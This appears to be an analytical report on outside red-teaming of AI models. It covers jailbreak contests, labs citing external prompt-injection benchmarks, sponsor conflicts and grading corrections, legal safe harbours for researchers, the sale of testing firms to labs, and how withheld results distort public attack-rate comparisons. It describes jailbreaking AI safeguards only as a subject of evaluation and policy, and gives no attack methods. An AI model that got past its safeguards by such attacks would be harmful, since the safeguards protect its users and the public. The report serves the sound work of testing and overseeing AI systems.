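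Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models took the top three places. The labs involved in the design knew what kinds of task to expect, which is a more realistic concern than biased attacks or scoring. The attacks came from contestants, who saw the models under random names, and government staff gave feedback on the scoring. Involvement also didn't reliably help a lab's models. Amazon worked on the scenarios too, but one of its models was the second most vulnerable when the researchers re-ran successful attacks on every model. xAI has no staff among the authors, and its Grok 4 was among the most resistant models in that test.

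Zico Kolter, one of the paper's senior authors, is also on OpenAI's board. Readers need to know this to judge the ranking, but OpenAI's models finished behind Anthropic's, so there is no sign that his board seat helped them.

After the contest, Gray Swan gave each participating lab all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. AISI and CAISI received the full dataset. The public got 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model, and the software for running the tests. A lab can check its own result, and the two government institutes can check the whole ranking, but outsiders have to rely on them or ask Gray Swan to run an evaluation.

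Contestants have less control than the labs. Under the arena rules in force in June 2025, they gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share their entries for any purpose. They also couldn't discuss a jailbreak with anyone until Gray Swan had awarded all the prizes, unless a contest had different rules. Read strictly, the ban on discussion would stop a contestant from warning another lab whose model had the same weakness.

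A lab can sponsor a contest in which its own model is attacked. Reflection disclosed in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it co-sponsored the October 2026 contest, which included its model Beam. This is a sensible way for a lab to buy attacks on its own model, but it would be a problem if the sponsor could keep a bad result out of the ranking. A host should therefore publish sponsors' rights along with their names.

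Gray Swan also sells safety training for open-weight models, so it could test a model, improve it and then rank it. Some government contests are stricter about commercial use. In one AI challenge run by NIST, the US standards agency, participants may publish their own results but can't use anyone's ranking in advertising.

### How labs use outside results

Labs cite outside tests mainly in system cards. The arena result in OpenAI's GPT-5 card is one of the more informative examples, because OpenAI gave the number of attempts as well as the number of jailbreak reports.

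Anthropic emphasises comparisons when it reports its results. It says Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and that its Mythos 5 results also apply to Fable 5. It later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Gray Swan built the benchmark, so "external" is accurate, but the benchmark isn't wholly independent of Anthropic. The March 2026 version consisted of successful attacks from the contest that Anthropic had proposed, and Gray Swan had given Anthropic the attacks on Claude and on open-weight models. Anthropic could have trained later models on those attacks, though there is no evidence that it did, and Gray Swan may have replaced them since. To rule out that possibility, a lab would need to give the benchmark's version in its system card and say whether it already had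 any of the attacks.

Labs can also influence how a benchmark grades answers. According to *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the firm and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark of 19 scenarios, and the published figures use the corrected grading. Correcting errors is good practice, but a lab has more reason to look for attacks wrongly counted as successful against its own model than for successful attacks the judge missed. Suppose a judge records 10 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts on each of two equally secure models, and 4 of each 10 are mistakes. If only one lab checks, its model's rate falls to 0.6% while the other's stays at 1%. The host should therefore apply every correction to all the models.

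Not all labs name their testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another developer confirmed that outside organisations had tested its model but preferred not to name them.

#### Anthropic's thousands of hours

When the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic defended the model's safeguards by citing outside testing. It said the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said the tests showed the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

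Readers could check very little of this at the time. Anthropic didn't name the private organisations, say how many of the hours came from its own staff, or give figures for the comparison with earlier models. In principle, AISI or the US government could have contradicted the account, which makes it more credible than a claim about anonymous testers alone.

The number of hours is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the total was 3,000. By the reasoning FAR.AI used for its cost floor, 3,000 hours without a success would still be compatible with one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar work. At that rate, 25 people working full time would find about one a week, though the true rate could be far lower.

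Later tests by others gave the claim some support. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5*, a results page for its automated scanner, lists 33 successes in 5,049 probes (0.65%) and a "Low Risk" rating. A scanner's fixed probes are a weaker test than expert attackers, but 0DIN does publish the count behind the rate.

### The outsider's risks

An uninvited firm normally has to attack a closed model through an account, which requires accepting the lab's terms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers. The terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited activities such as jailbreaking and bypassing safety guardrails, with little allowance for people doing so to improve safety.

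The usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what led to them. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open a new account.

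A ban could hurt a testing firm even more if its own products run on the same lab's models. Attacking open-weight models doesn't risk a ban, since nobody needs an account to attack a downloaded copy. Longpre and colleagues think this is one reason researchers concentrated on Meta's Llama models.

Lawsuits are a more remote risk. In the United States, a lab could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is uncertain. Deliberately breaking the copyright provision for commercial gain can also be a crime, and no promise from a lab would prevent prosecution.

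#### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked labs to make two commitments to researchers acting in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the lab's disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore access if the lab suspends them by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

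Longpre and colleagues argue that anyone who misused a model would still be liable, even if they claimed to be a researcher, because protection would depend on their conduct, which they would have to justify afterwards. They also suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance.

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, which meant the protection was weakest when a finding embarrassed them. Longpre and colleagues build on a US Justice Department definition of good faith, which requires researchers to use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. A testing firm could easily meet that standard if it reports a flaw privately and waits for a fix, but might not if it publishes a working jailbreak on launch day above a link to its product.

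Protection has improved somewhat since then. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. According to CyberScoop, these companies can show a banner on their HackerOne profile, so a firm can check for it before testing. OpenAI runs its vulnerability programme on another platform, Bugcrowd, so a firm testing its models has to read OpenAI's own terms.

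Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 also implies permission to look for them, at least within the programme's rules. That permission may not cover other models or other subjects, such as biological weapons.

Testing firms can offer similar protection to people who find flaws in the firms' own products. Gray Swan says in its *Security* policy that it won't take legal action against researchers who report vulnerabilities in good faith, and it asks them to give it reasonable time to respond before they publish.

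### Whether public attacks cost a firm access or win it work

Some people in the field worry that they will lose access if they embarrass a lab. The account suspensions are the best evidence for this, but the known cases involve individual researchers, not testing firms. Longpre and colleagues also describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. If that impression is right, a firm might lose opportunities without being banned.

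Public disputes don't always end a relationship. Amazon's warning led to the suspension of Anthropic's most capable public model, yet Anthropic then worked with Amazon on the draft severity scale. But Amazon is a major investor and supplier, so Anthropic could hardly stop dealing with it, and a start-up with 20 employees doesn't have that protection. Anthropic also publicly rejected Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, but it is unclear whether Pliny lost any access as a result.

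Other cases suggest that public attacks help a firm get hired. Haize Labs had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI within about six months of publicly jailbreaking Meta's Llama 3. Three of Gray Swan's leading researchers, Andy Zou, Matt Fredrikson and Kolter, co-wrote a 2023 paper on attacks that carried over between language models, and several labs later became their customers or sponsors.

Neither case proves that the attack led to the work. Anthropic may have hired Haize Labs before the Llama 3 demonstration, and Gray Swan's founders already had strong academic reputations. The labs known to have used Haize Labs competed with the lab it had attacked, so attacking one lab may be a good way to impress its rivals. A private demonstration can also be enough, as it was for RunSybil's founder.

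The available evidence probably overstates how often publishing an attack on a lab's models leads to work from that lab. A firm that wins a lab as a client will announce it if it can, but one that never hears back has nothing to announce, and labs don't publish lists of firms they decided not to hire. A fair test would follow every firm that published an attack on a given lab's models and compare how much work each got from that lab before and afterwards.

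Careful, original attacks probably help a testing firm's relationship with a lab more often than they hurt it, especially when the lab hears about them first. The more common drawback of a good relationship may be that the firm publishes less, because it now needs written approval for findings it could once release freely.

### When a lab buys a tester

OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, when the firm was about two years old, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo was known for its tools, so the deal is little evidence that public jailbreaks build a firm's reputation, but it does affect how far customers can rely on Promptfoo's tests.

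OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. This should make testing easier for Frontier's customers, but the company selling the platform would also supply the test of its security. Customers should treat a good result like one from a lab's internal testing, which may be thorough and honest but is not independent.

The purchase also affects tests of other labs' models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* reports 130,000 monthly users of Promptfoo's open-source tools, who work with models from several providers. If the tools later rated a Claude or Gemini model poorly, the result would come from a competitor's software. A company might also hesitate to use a commercial service that could reveal to OpenAI the weaknesses of a product built on a rival's model.

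OpenAI has promised to continue the open-source project. This reduces the first problem, because anyone can read the code and check whether the tests treat one lab's models unfairly, but it doesn't help with the second. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how Promptfoo would handle tests of competitors' models or who at OpenAI could see the results. Customers who test several labs' models should get both answers in writing.

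The security companies that bought Lakera, CalypsoAI and SPLX don't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic in frontier models, so they have less reason to favour one lab.

### How confidentiality can distort the public record

Suppose testing firms run 20 tests on models from client labs and 20 on equally secure models from other labs. In each group, half the tests find an attack success rate of 5% and half find 25%, so the true average is 15%.

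The clients allow publication of all their good results but only two of the bad ones. Firms publish all the bad results for other labs, which make better news, but only four of the good ones. The public record then looks like this:

| | 5% results published | 25% results published | Public average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' models | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8.3% | 15% |
| Other labs' models | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19.3% | 15% |

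The other labs' models look more than twice as easy to attack, although every published number is correct. More tests wouldn't correct this impression if firms kept choosing what to publish in the same way.

Just knowing how many results are missing would help a lot. The clients have eight missing results. If these were all 5%, the clients' average would be 7%, and if they were all 25%, it would be 15%. The other labs have six missing results, so on the same assumptions their average could be anywhere from 15% to 21%. Readers could then see that the two groups might be equally secure.

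A withheld result isn't always misleading, because private testing is meant to help clients fix problems. Suppose the clients repaired six of the models with unpublished bad results before release and cut their rates to 5%. The true average for the released models would then be 9%, close to the public figure of 8.3%. The clients would have better models, partly because they paid for testing. Readers therefore need to know how many results the firm withheld and whether it tested the final version of each model.

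The strength of this effect is unknown because the unpublished results are confidential. Some published results go against it. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI itself drew attention to a universal jailbreak that AISI found for GPT-5.5. 0DIN published its favourable scan of Fable 5. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the anonymous models all had middling success rates, so anonymity didn't hide the worst results. But AISI is a government body that doesn't depend on labs for business, and a contest with fixed entrants allows less selection than private testing.

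A firm that publishes rankings or comparisons could correct most of the distortion by disclosing:

- which of the labs have paid it, sponsored its contests or received its services in the past year;
- how many tests it ran on each lab's models, and how many of the results it hasn't published;
- whether a lab could edit the results, block them or keep its name out;
- whether the result is for the released version, and whether the firm tested again after any fix;
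- whether the lab had seen the attacks before the test.

In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to describe the system they tested, the effort they spent and their checks for errors. Those details help readers judge a single result, but the list doesn't include who paid for the test or who approved its publication.

A firm has to secure the right to disclose these facts before it signs a contract. The OpenAI excerpts treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, so a firm that waits until it has a result may be unable to explain why the result is missing. It could agree with the lab in advance that both will publish the outcome, whatever it is, after a fixed time for repairs.

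Labs could name every outside tester in their system cards, including those whose results they left out. A testing firm with only one lab as a customer can't report how many results were withheld without revealing which lab they concern. AISI or CAISI could collect these counts from many firms and publish the totals, which would show how many results were withheld without identifying anyone's model.
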